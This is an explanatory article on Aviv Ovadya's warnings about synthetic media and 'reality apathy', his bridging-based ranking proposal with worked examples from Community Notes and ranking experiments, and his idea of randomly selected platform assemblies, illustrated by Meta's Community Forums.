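# Aviv Ovadya on synthetic media, bridging-based ranking and democratic control of platforms and AI

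## The warnings: infocalypse and reality apathy

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who works on how communication technology affects what the public knows and how it makes decisions. He earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote software for companies including Quora and Google, according to his Tow Center biography. Warzel (2018) reports in *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*, a BuzzFeed News profile, that Ovadya dropped his work in early 2016 because he believed the big platforms rewarded misleading and polarizing material and that nothing would stop anyone who exploited them. He became a fellow of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and founding chief technologist of the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. According to the Michigan center's biography of him, he led development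 there of the Iffy Quotient, a measure of how much of the most popular material on large platforms came from unreliable sites. He was a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center in 2021–22 and later became an affiliate of the university's Berkman Klein Center.

Ovadya warned of a society that loses the ability to agree on facts. He traced much of the danger to what platforms reward, so he proposed bridging-based ranking, which gives attention to content that opposing groups approve of. He also proposed that platform assemblies of randomly selected people decide what platforms should reward. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on applying such assemblies to AI, through the AI and Democracy Foundation.

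### How a feed chooses

A recommender system is software that picks, from the thousands of posts or videos it could show a user, the few dozen the user will actually meet, and puts them in order. It usually works in a loop. The system gathers candidates. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click on each one, comment on it, share it or keep watching. A formula merges the predictions into a score, and the feed runs from the highest score down. Whatever the user does next becomes training data. In its simplest form:

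score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company's staff choose.

Engagement-based ranking orders content mainly by predictions of this kind. Suppose a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. An accurate report about a bank, with a 4% chance of a click and a 0.5% chance of a comment, scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. A false rumour about the same bank, with chances of 6% and 3%, scores 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 and ranks higher. The formula doesn't take accuracy into account. The rumour ranks higher because people are more likely to respond to it, and a false story that few people responded to would rank low.

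Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters, including deepfakes, which realistically imitate real people. Ovadya feared what would happen when such material became easy to make and entered feeds that work this way.

### Two words for a breakdown

A few weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, Ovadya gave a talk titled "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Neal Stephenson had already used the word in the novel *Snow Crash* (1992), and programmers who campaigned for strong encryption in the 1990s joked about the "four horsemen of the infocalypse", the criminals whom officials invoke when they want encryption restricted. Ovadya (2018) instead defined infocalypse as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas" in *What’s Worse Than Fake News?*, a commentary that first ran in the Washington Post that February.

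He opened the commentary by asking whether a civilization suffers more when everyone believes lies or when no one believes anything. The two failures call for different evidence, because fabrications persuade people in the first case, while in the second not even true reports do. Much of the later research on AI and elections has been about persuasion, whereas Ovadya's most distinctive idea is about the loss of belief.

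That idea is reality apathy, in which people give up on telling true from false because the effort seems too great. In Warzel's profile it grows out of "automated laser phishing", in which software scans people's public posts and writes messages that seem to come from someone they know. Ovadya's example was a fake email from a friend whose reply the target has been anxiously awaiting. If all spam looked like that, he said, people would ignore their inboxes. Citizens who face a constant stream of plausible falsehoods could likewise stop following the news, and democracy would lose the informed public it depends on. Ovadya added that this already happens in places where information is poor and people assume it is wrong. He also described "human puppets", a cross-border market in people whom buyers can manipulate. A client who now rents a thousand bot accounts would instead rent influence over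 a thousand real people. Ovadya called such long-range scenarios far-fetched but would not rule them out.

Reality apathy is easily confused with the liar's dividend, which is a guilty person's ability to dismiss real evidence as fake because deepfakes exist. But the liar's dividend depends on an audience that still cares whether evidence is real, and an apathetic audience has stopped caring. In Warzel's profile, another researcher, Renee DiResta, raises the liar's dividend, citing Donald Trump's denial that the voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape was his. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives two more early cases, in which allegations of a faked video helped to justify a coup attempt in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

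News avoidance is a much broader habit than reality apathy. People skip the news because it depresses or bores them, often without doubting it, so a rise in avoidance would not by itself show that Ovadya was right. Alexa Wehsener's looser 2020 definition of reality apathy, apathy about improving the world, is closer to political resignation, and researchers can test only the narrower sense.

### Testing the argument

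Ovadya warns that AI makes convincing fabrication easy, that platforms spread whatever holds attention, accurate or not, and that detection tools and institutions adapt too slowly. He argues that people who can no longer tell true from false then disbelieve everything or withdraw, and that such a public cannot hold its representatives to account.

Fabrication did become cheap. In 2019, in MIT Technology Review's *Ethical deepfake tools*, Ovadya conceded that the obstacles were still too high for most malicious actors. In January 2024, a New Orleans street magician cloned President Joe Biden's voice for a robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay home. He said the audio took 20 minutes and one dollar to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a larger effort in which Iranian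 operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some of the outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

The effect of the low price is less clear. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of doing the same thing without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project's finding that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech or footage from an unrelated event, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated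 content in misinformation about the 2024 US election.

That is a good answer to the claim that one deepfake gives a propagandist new powers over a crowd, but a weaker one to laser phishing, where every target gets a different message that a human forger would have to make from scratch. Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately left scams out of their argument, treating them as a separate problem with separate remedies. A list of election incidents that reporters noticed would also miss most private messages.

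Ovadya and these critics agree about reach more than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that distribution is the bottleneck for influence operations and that AI does not lower its cost. If so, a great deal depends on how platforms distribute content, which was Ovadya's complaint in 2016. They disagree about demand. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out falsehoods that fit their worldview, so extra supply mostly reaches partisans who already agree. A better ranking formula would then help less than Ovadya hopes, because people would look for those falsehoods anyway. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds a social limit on deception, finding that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional because hidden deception can bring legal trouble and damage their reputations.

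American campaigns in 2026 got around the bottleneck by buying reach. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted more than 220 midterm ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose its source. Chris Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. This looks like a change in practice, since 19 of the 22 campaign uses in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 sample seemed meant to improve materials rather than mislead anyone.

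Ad counts and spending measure the supply of ads, though, and political advertising has a poor record of changing minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) is the fullest statement of the case that these fears are overblown. It cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

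Detection has lagged, at least for ordinary users. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rebutted election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. Chatbots are poor tools for detecting fakes, but they are what many people have available. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions now use them to look up election information.

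Professionals do better because they can check a suspect image against eyewitnesses and photographs from other angles, as Simon and Altay point out. Journalists did this in 2024 to answer the claim that Kamala Harris had faked a picture of a rally crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and the plane in the picture showed no reflection of them because it was angled away, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explains. Existing law also covered the Biden robocall, for which the Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine. But these cases were public and involved public figures. Someone who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice has no other witnesses or photographs to check it against.

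Everything then depends on how people respond, and the evidence on that is thin. The best-supported finding is the Alan Turing Institute's. The British research institute found no significant evidence that AI altered election results in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, and Simon and Altay reach much the same conclusion. This is strong evidence against a world in which everyone believes lies, but almost none against one in which no one believes anything, because voters who have given up on the news can still vote for their usual party, and the results would look normal.

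As evidence of disbelief, Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues (2024), who showed participants one short deepfake. Those who saw it rated every type of media as less credible afterwards, even after the researchers told them the clip was fake. Participants also lost confidence in their ability to tell real from fake, whether they had watched authentic or manipulated material. This looks like the first step towards reality apathy, but the study had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. On the liar's dividend, Simon and Altay cite Schiff and colleagues (2023) as limited evidence that falsely calling something fake can help a politician, and they doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying.

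They argue more broadly that people judge a claim more by its source than by how realistic it looks, so a weak video from a trusted outlet persuades more people than a convincing one from a dubious account. They cite the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, who observes that societies adjusted to staged photographs and to Photoshop. Habgood-Coote also questioned the "catastrophic predictions" in Marketplace's *Should we worry about deepfakes and an “epistemic apocalypse”?* (2023). People may respond to more fakes by becoming choosier and relying more on sources they already trust.

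This is plausible but less comforting than it sounds, because if each camp retreats to its own trusted sources, individuals keep their beliefs while the society loses its common facts. That would fit Ovadya's definition of an infocalypse fairly well. Simon and Altay also wrote in July 2025, before the midterm ads. By September 2026, experts were worried that voters would start to doubt real footage, as Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Their worry doesn't show that voters had started to do so, and data on political AI content was scarce. The research for Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* required building a new archive of such content because so little systematic data existed.

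Ovadya told Warzel in 2018 that "alarmism can be good", but Simon and Altay think alarm about AI could itself lower trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. The Harris episode gives their view some support, because the public had heard for months that a surge of fakes was coming when a real photograph came under suspicion.

### Scoring the forecasts

Ovadya was right about the tools. He said in 2018 that the game would change "when anyone can do it because it's trivial", and it is now trivial to synthesize voices, still images and prose. He deserves less credit for predicting "polity simulation", his name for floods of machine-written pleas that legislators cannot tell from those of real constituents. More than a million bot accounts had already swamped the Federal Communications Commission's comment system in 2017, so he was extending a pattern that others could see.

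There is no publicly known case of "diplomacy manipulation", in which a fabricated clip of a leader declaring war provokes a reckless retaliation. The closest case is Gabon, where an accusation of fakery caused the damage. Nor has anyone documented people withdrawing from the news en masse because of the work of checking it. Simon and Altay found little evidence of widespread doubt about all information as of mid-2025.

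The infocalypse is too vague a prediction to score. Ovadya gave no measure or threshold for it, and Warzel gives the horizon as the next two decades, to about 2038. When Warzel asked which warning signs to watch for, Ovadya answered, "I'm not sure, really." The prediction about human puppets is also too vague, since paid influencers already exist and nobody has said what would make a market in manipulable people "mature." Reality apathy could become a testable forecast with modest work. Researchers would need to ask the same population every year whether they have stopped trying to check what they see, and whether they stopped because of the effort.

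### Early proposals

Ovadya's 2018 commentary proposed continuous monitoring of the information ecosystem, review boards to assess the social impact of AI research, technical infrastructure to prove when and where a video was recorded, and markets that "reward reality". The last proposal led to his later work on ranking, but he first took up the social impact of AI research, with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge.

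According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, a capability causes lasting harm only if malicious actors hear about it, manage to deploy it and find it worth using. As a tool becomes easier to use, more people gain access to it, and that access can't be taken back. They call this the access ratchet. Delay therefore has some value even where a ban would fail, because it gives defenders time. They also see more options than publishing or not publishing. Researchers can decide what to release (a running system, a trained model, the code, only a paper), when to release it (at once, after a fixed delay, in stages) and to whom. For tools that imitate people, they suggest requiring consent from the person imitated, adding watermarks and keeping a central record of every alteration. They recommend no single policy and acknowledge that restraint is difficult, because two harmless papers can combine into something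 dangerous and a group that won't hold back gains an edge over groups that do.

Experience since then has been mixed. OpenAI withheld its most capable GPT-2 language models in 2019, partly for fear of misinformation. Meta released the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan have seen no evidence that it led to large-scale voter persuasion. That weakens the case for withholding text models on these grounds. Voice cloning fits the ratchet better. In 2019 the company Lyrebird required users to speak set phrases before it would clone a voice, so recordings of someone else were not enough. Five years later the magician in New Orleans could clone a voice without passing such a check.

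By 2023 Ovadya had shifted from slowing systems down to preparing society for them. He had served on the GPT-4 "red team", a group of outside experts who attacked OpenAI's model before its release to find weaknesses. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, he argued that the economic incentives to slow development did not exist, and he proposed "violet teaming". While a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, a violet team would use the new technology to defend the institutions and public goods, such as trust, that the system might damage. For example, it might build tools that flag fraud or manipulation in incoming text, and the people building them might get access to the technology before its public release.

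Under the proposal, the developer decides who gets early access and which institutions are worth defending. In the same interview, Ovadya said it was not enough to give everyone the technology or to trust corporations to be responsible, so he was exploring whether a representative sample of the people affected could decide what the limits should be.

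## Bridging: rewarding content that opposing groups approve

Ovadya's early call for markets that "reward reality" became a specific proposal four years later, in *Bridging-Based Ranking*. Ovadya (2022) argued that because attention brings money, status and power, feeds influence what politicians, journalists and entertainers produce, as well as which existing posts people see. Engagement-based ranking rewards them for being divisive, and Ovadya wanted a system that rewards them for bridging divides.

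### What counts as bridging

Bridging means increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, without requiring agreement. Bridging-based ranking directs attention to content that does this. Ovadya gives the example of a Twitter user who might see either of two articles about immigration. One would leave readers ranting and scrolling, which engagement-based ranking rewards. The other would help opponents understand each other, and a bridging system would rank it higher even if fewer people clicked on it.

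Ovadya refined the idea with Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London. They treat bridging as a matter of degree. Any system that allocates attention, such as a feed, a search engine, a newspaper or a person chairing a meeting, makes understanding across divides a little more or less likely. A platform could add a bridging term to its scoring formula, next to the terms for clicks and comments, and staff could make the system more or less bridging by changing that term's weight.

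Bridging differs from consensus, since two people can come to respect each other's reasons and still vote differently. It also differs from centrism. A forceful article against immigration could bridge if supporters of immigration found it fair, and a bland plea for moderation might fail to bridge because it annoyed both sides. Showing people more opposing views is not enough either, and Ovadya cites work by Bail and colleagues (2018) suggesting that such exposure can increase polarization.

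### Chronological feeds and user-chosen algorithms

Many critics of engagement-based ranking want platforms to show posts in chronological order. Ovadya objects that this is still a ranking, and that it rewards whoever posts most. It offers nothing to a new user who follows nobody, and it doesn't suit services such as YouTube that recommend videos from strangers. He also notes that WhatsApp shows messages chronologically, yet seems to have had many of social media's problems in Kenya, India and Brazil.

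Later experiments support Ovadya's narrow point that chronological feeds are no cure. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that restored chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram and another that switched X users between chronological and algorithmic feeds. Neither found any change in affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side. These results are also a problem for him, because if engagement-based ranking were a strong cause of hostility, taking people off it should have made them less hostile. His best answer is that the experiments changed what some users saw but not the incentives of the people who post. That is fair, but it means his central claim, about incentives, remains untested.

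Under another proposal, which Francis Fukuyama and colleagues (2021) call middleware, outside companies would rank content for users. Ovadya says he would enjoy that control himself, but he objects that a politician who gains from outrage would still do so, because enough users would pick feeds that reward it. Fukuyama and colleagues concede that tailored feeds might divide Americans further, but they consider concentrated platform power the greater danger. Ovadya considers divisiveness at least as dangerous. He would accept user choice if every available algorithm included some bridging, much as buyers can choose any car that meets safety standards. Someone would then have to define bridging for all the algorithms, which would restore some of the concentrated power that middleware was meant to break up.

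### From likes to a bridging score

A bridging system needs a model of who tends to agree with whom. Many platforms already have one, because their software uses past behaviour to place users in a mathematical space, with those who react alike close together. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan has used in policymaking, does something similar with votes on short statements, then sorts participants into two to five groups.

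The system also needs a signal that an item bridges the divides in that model. Ovadya and Thorburn describe signals from interaction patterns, surveys and content. The most developed interaction pattern is diverse approval, in which people who usually disagree approve of the same item. Software can detect it without analyzing the item's content, which matters in countries whose languages platforms handle badly.

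A survey signal could come from the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings is a common measure of affective polarization. A platform could survey a few users, then use their answers and what they had recently seen to predict how everyone else would answer. For a content signal, a classifier could detect contemptuous or dehumanizing language.

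An invented example shows how diverse approval affects a ranking. Two groups of 100 people see a partisan post (A), a thoughtful post about the same dispute (B) and a puppy video (C).

| Post | Likes, group 1 | Likes, group 2 | Total likes | Product of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, partisan | 80 | 5 | 85 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| B, thoughtful | 35 | 30 | 65 | 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 |
| C, puppies | 40 | 38 | 78 | 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.152 |

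Ranking by total likes gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by the product gives C, B, A, because the product penalizes lopsided support. This moves the divisive post, A, to last place, but the top post, C, is a video that doesn't help anyone understand their opponents. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this problem. A designer can reduce it by comparing political posts only with one another, which leaves B ahead of A. Even so, the product penalizes an accurate report that one group happens to dislike in the same way as an inflammatory post.

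### Community Notes

The best-known working example of diverse approval is a feature on X that ranks corrections rather than posts. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which ones the public sees. X, then called Twitter, launched the feature as Birdwatch in January 2021. Ovadya did not design it, but cited it in May 2022 as an existing system.

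Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the algorithm. It codes each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful), and it models the rating that user u gives note n as:

rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u · g_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and h_u is the user's leniency. f_u and g_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these positions from rating patterns, not from anyone's declared party. The product of f_u and g_n is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. X publishes a note if i_n reaches 0.4.

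The technique is called matrix factorization because it approximates a huge table of users and notes with a few numbers for each user and each note. The software estimates all the terms together. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain that the software penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before it credits the note.

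Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (h_u = 0) and that the two camps are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale. One camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0. Without the penalties, a g_n of 0.5 accounts for the split, and i_n is 0.2, too low for publication. The result is the same if the approving camp is four times as large, so a majority can't get a note published on its own. If both camps rate the note 1, the viewpoint term is zero and i_n is 0.7.

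Published notes are often accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. But a note's effect depends heavily on how quickly it appears. According to research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues, a note attached within 12 hours cuts a post's reposts by about 50%, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

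X publishes few of the notes submitted. The share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to the online publication Indicator. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, using data up to June 2026, put the overall share at about 10% and describe it as declining. They also report that a handful of AI note writers now produce most of the published notes. A low share isn't a failure in itself, since a filter should reject bad notes, but this one also loses or blocks good ones.

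Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on political and health posts were especially likely to disappear. Once a note became visible, it received many new ratings. Raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Some of the notes that disappeared may have deserved to lose their status, but the pattern suggests that agreement among a few early raters often breaks down when a larger and more partisan group rates the note.

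Raters also respond to the rules. In September 2022 the platform began tying people's right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters on the minority side then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a helpful rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The programme was also expanding quickly after Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift. If the rule explains much of it, bridging-based ranking has a problem, because raters who conform to protect their standing look the same in the data as raters who have become more open-minded.

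Community Notes failed in a Los Angeles case where the facts were easy to check. After the mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An Associated Press feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his, and Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but X displayed none of the 60 because the raters did not agree, although the notes had plenty of ratings.

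DiResta concludes that a faction determined to believe a falsehood can veto its correction. She chose a striking failure, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. She also thinks the system works well on scams and miracle cures, which no party defends. But the veto follows directly from the formula, because a note that one camp rejects gets a low i_n, however strong its evidence.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have nevertheless launched similar features, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, although Indicator found no visible trace of YouTube's version. Alimohammadi and colleagues add Bluesky to the list and describe the efforts outside X as experimental. These systems select notes but don't change the order of the feed. Facebook has come a little closer to Ovadya's proposal by using diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments, according to Stray and colleagues.

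### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested whether a different feed would make people less hostile. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the five algorithms or to an unaltered feed. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, and the final sample was 9,386 people.

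In the table, polarization is an index that combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable, politically varied outlets | −0.044† | +0.19 |
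| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised compassionate or reasoned posts and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36† |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised compassionate or reasoned posts only | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51† |

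Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of roughly 40, though that result alone was significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

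Diverse Approval is the algorithm closest to Ovadya's idea, and Thorburn helped build it. It had no significant effect on polarization and was the only one that reduced time on X. The result is disappointing, but the test was weak. The algorithm relied on a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, rather than on approvals from real party members, and the team did not systematically validate those guesses. It also started only in October. The margin of error for its effect on polarization runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so it could have worked as well as the best of the others or not at all.

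In the closest comparable experiment, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved polarizing posts down X users' feeds for ten days and narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 points. Demoting hostile posts may therefore do more than promoting friendly ones. The results for the two Uprank algorithms fit this idea, since only the one that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect, but the difference between them could be chance. However, Add News demoted nothing and did at least as well as either Uprank algorithm.

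Ovadya had argued that platforms might adopt bridging out of self-interest, because it could please advertisers, calm regulators and reduce the cost of moderation. The experiment suggests that platforms would lose little of their users' time by doing so. Stray and colleagues report that, overall, daily time spent rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. However, these figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank algorithms combined, so they are probably weak evidence about the other three.

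Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two algorithms that reduced hostility also made the feed less pleasant. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the extension could not change feeds on phones and gave the people who post no reason to behave differently. Ovadya cares most about this effect on how people post, which only a platform could test.

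### What a metric can miss

Austin Clyde, then a doctoral student in computer science, objected to the basic idea in response to an earlier draft of Ovadya's argument. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) warned that a system that optimizes a bridging score will come to treat pluralism as a defect. The easiest way to raise the score may be to bury or soften opposing views. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should tone down alarming news so that more people approve of it. He accepts that small groups of citizens who deliberate face to face often become less polarized, but they also leave with opinions they have thought through and can defend. A feed that quietly rearranges posts doesn't help its users form such opinions.

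Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and he calls for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. His main reply is that no ranking is neutral. A chronological feed also determines which people and ideas succeed, so platforms can't avoid the choice. This refutes the idea that leaving feeds alone is the safe option, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the climate example. Ranking by diverse approval gives a low score to any true statement that one camp resents, which is how the Los Angeles notes failed. It would also give a low score to a movement that most people dislike at first.

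Ovadya and Thorburn themselves raise harder cases. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would earn approval from both sides. A platform would need another rule to exclude such a post, because counting approvals would not. They also accept that some divides may not be worth bridging, for example where one group denies another's human rights.

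Their most troubling case comes from Stanford's Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large test of ways to reduce partisan hostility. One intervention lowered people's animosity towards the other party but raised their support for partisan violence. A platform that tracked only the feeling thermometer would have recorded a success. More measurements would reveal the conflict, but somebody would still have to decide how much extra support for violence, if any, to accept in exchange for warmer feelings. Ovadya would give such decisions to an assembly of the people affected.

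## Platform democracy: letting randomly selected people decide

Ovadya would take some contested policy decisions away from company executives, including how much weight a feed should give to bridging, whether to carry political ads, and how to balance privacy against safety. Under platform democracy, the people a platform affects would make these decisions through democratic processes. Ovadya published the idea in October 2021 in *Towards Platform Democracy*, a Belfer Center working paper that expanded a two-page proposal he had been sharing privately since 2020.

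Ovadya modeled platform democracy on the citizens' assembly, a group that organizers choose by lottery to mirror a population. He calls such a group a platform assembly when it decides a question of platform policy. He did not want users to elect a "platform president".

### From lottery to vote

A citizens' assembly has three phases. In the selection phase, organizers draw members by lottery, balancing the group to resemble the population in age, education and similar traits. They pay members for their time and may help with childcare, travel or internet access. In the learning phase, which takes one to three weekends, members hear from experts and interested parties and discuss the material in small groups with trained facilitators. In the deliberation phase, which takes at least one more weekend, they develop proposals, debate them and vote. The public can watch the hearings, but the small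 groups meet in private.

Ovadya's worked example is political advertising on Facebook in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, gives a fixed sum to a neutral organizer and sets the question of which political ads Facebook should allow and how advertisers may target them. He commits Facebook in advance to adopting any proposal that wins more than 70% of the assembly's vote, and to explaining in detail any refusal to adopt one that wins more than 50%. The organizer invites all American users to enter the lottery and draws about 100 of them. Members of Congress, campaign groups, academics and Facebook's own staff then make their cases to the assembly. The process could take less than three months.

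Suppose 74 of the 100 members vote to ban targeting by religion and 58 vote to ban political ads. Facebook would have to stop the targeting, but it could keep the ads if it published its reasons. Ovadya's wording also lets Zuckerberg make only one of the two promises, and a company that promised only to explain its refusals could reject every recommendation.

*Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder, 2023) describes how Facebook let all its users vote on its rules from 2009 to 2012 but agreed to be bound only if 30% took part. In 2009 fewer than 1% did. Some notices went to spam folders, and one columnist estimated that working out what the vote was about would take an hour. In 2012 Facebook asked users whether to abolish the votes. A huge majority of voters said no, but turnout again fell short and the company abolished the votes. An assembly avoids the turnout problem because it pays a few people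 to study a question for several weekends instead of relying on millions to do so unpaid.

Ovadya also distinguishes assemblies from expert bodies. Facebook's Oversight Board, whose first members the company picked, works like a court and rules mainly on particular posts, whereas a platform assembly would write the policy. Experts would brief the assembly's members, as they brief executives now, but the members would decide, and they would have little money or reputation at stake.

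### Meta's Community Forums

In June 2022, Ovadya said in Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy* that several major platforms were evaluating platform assemblies after promising early pilots. He would not name them. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had just finished a pilot, which Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* linked to his idea but did not credit him with any role in. He may have influenced it, but publicly he has been an outside commentator on Meta's forums. In *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023), for example, he put the word "democratic" in quotation marks.

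Meta has held at least six of these events, which it calls Community Forums.

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Climate content, 2022 | 257 in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the US | Misleading posts that fact-checkers can't debunk |
| Metaverse, 2022 | More than 6,000 in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots |
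| Generative AI, October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should interact with users and personalize their help |
| Industry-wide, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | Uses of AI agents and limits on them |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | 319 in the US | What AI glasses may record and who makes the rules |

The climate pilot came closest to Ovadya's design. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that ran the pilot with Meta, asked three online assemblies to choose among informing users, reducing the spread of misleading posts, banning them and doing nothing. All three preferred informing users, for example with labels. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would stifle discussion. Meta at first kept the result private and said it was taking it "under advisement". It later told BIT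 that it had used the lessons in several projects, including a tool for attaching reliable climate information to comments. Some of those projects, such as its Climate Science Center, already existed.

The later forums used deliberative polling, a method from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read briefings, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how opinions change, but unlike members of a platform assembly, participants don't draft a policy together and vote on it.

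The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after each of the three AI forums it compares. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Among Americans, the share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Learning about AI could explain the increases, but so could briefings that favored it. An advisory committee vetted the 2025 materials, and a control group took the surveys without deliberating, though a control group can't show whether the briefings were fair.

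The answers about AI glasses were somewhat unfavorable to the industry. Opposition to glasses that automatically choose when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell only slightly, from 18.2% to 16.0%, so most of the net change came from people who had been neutral or had no opinion. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

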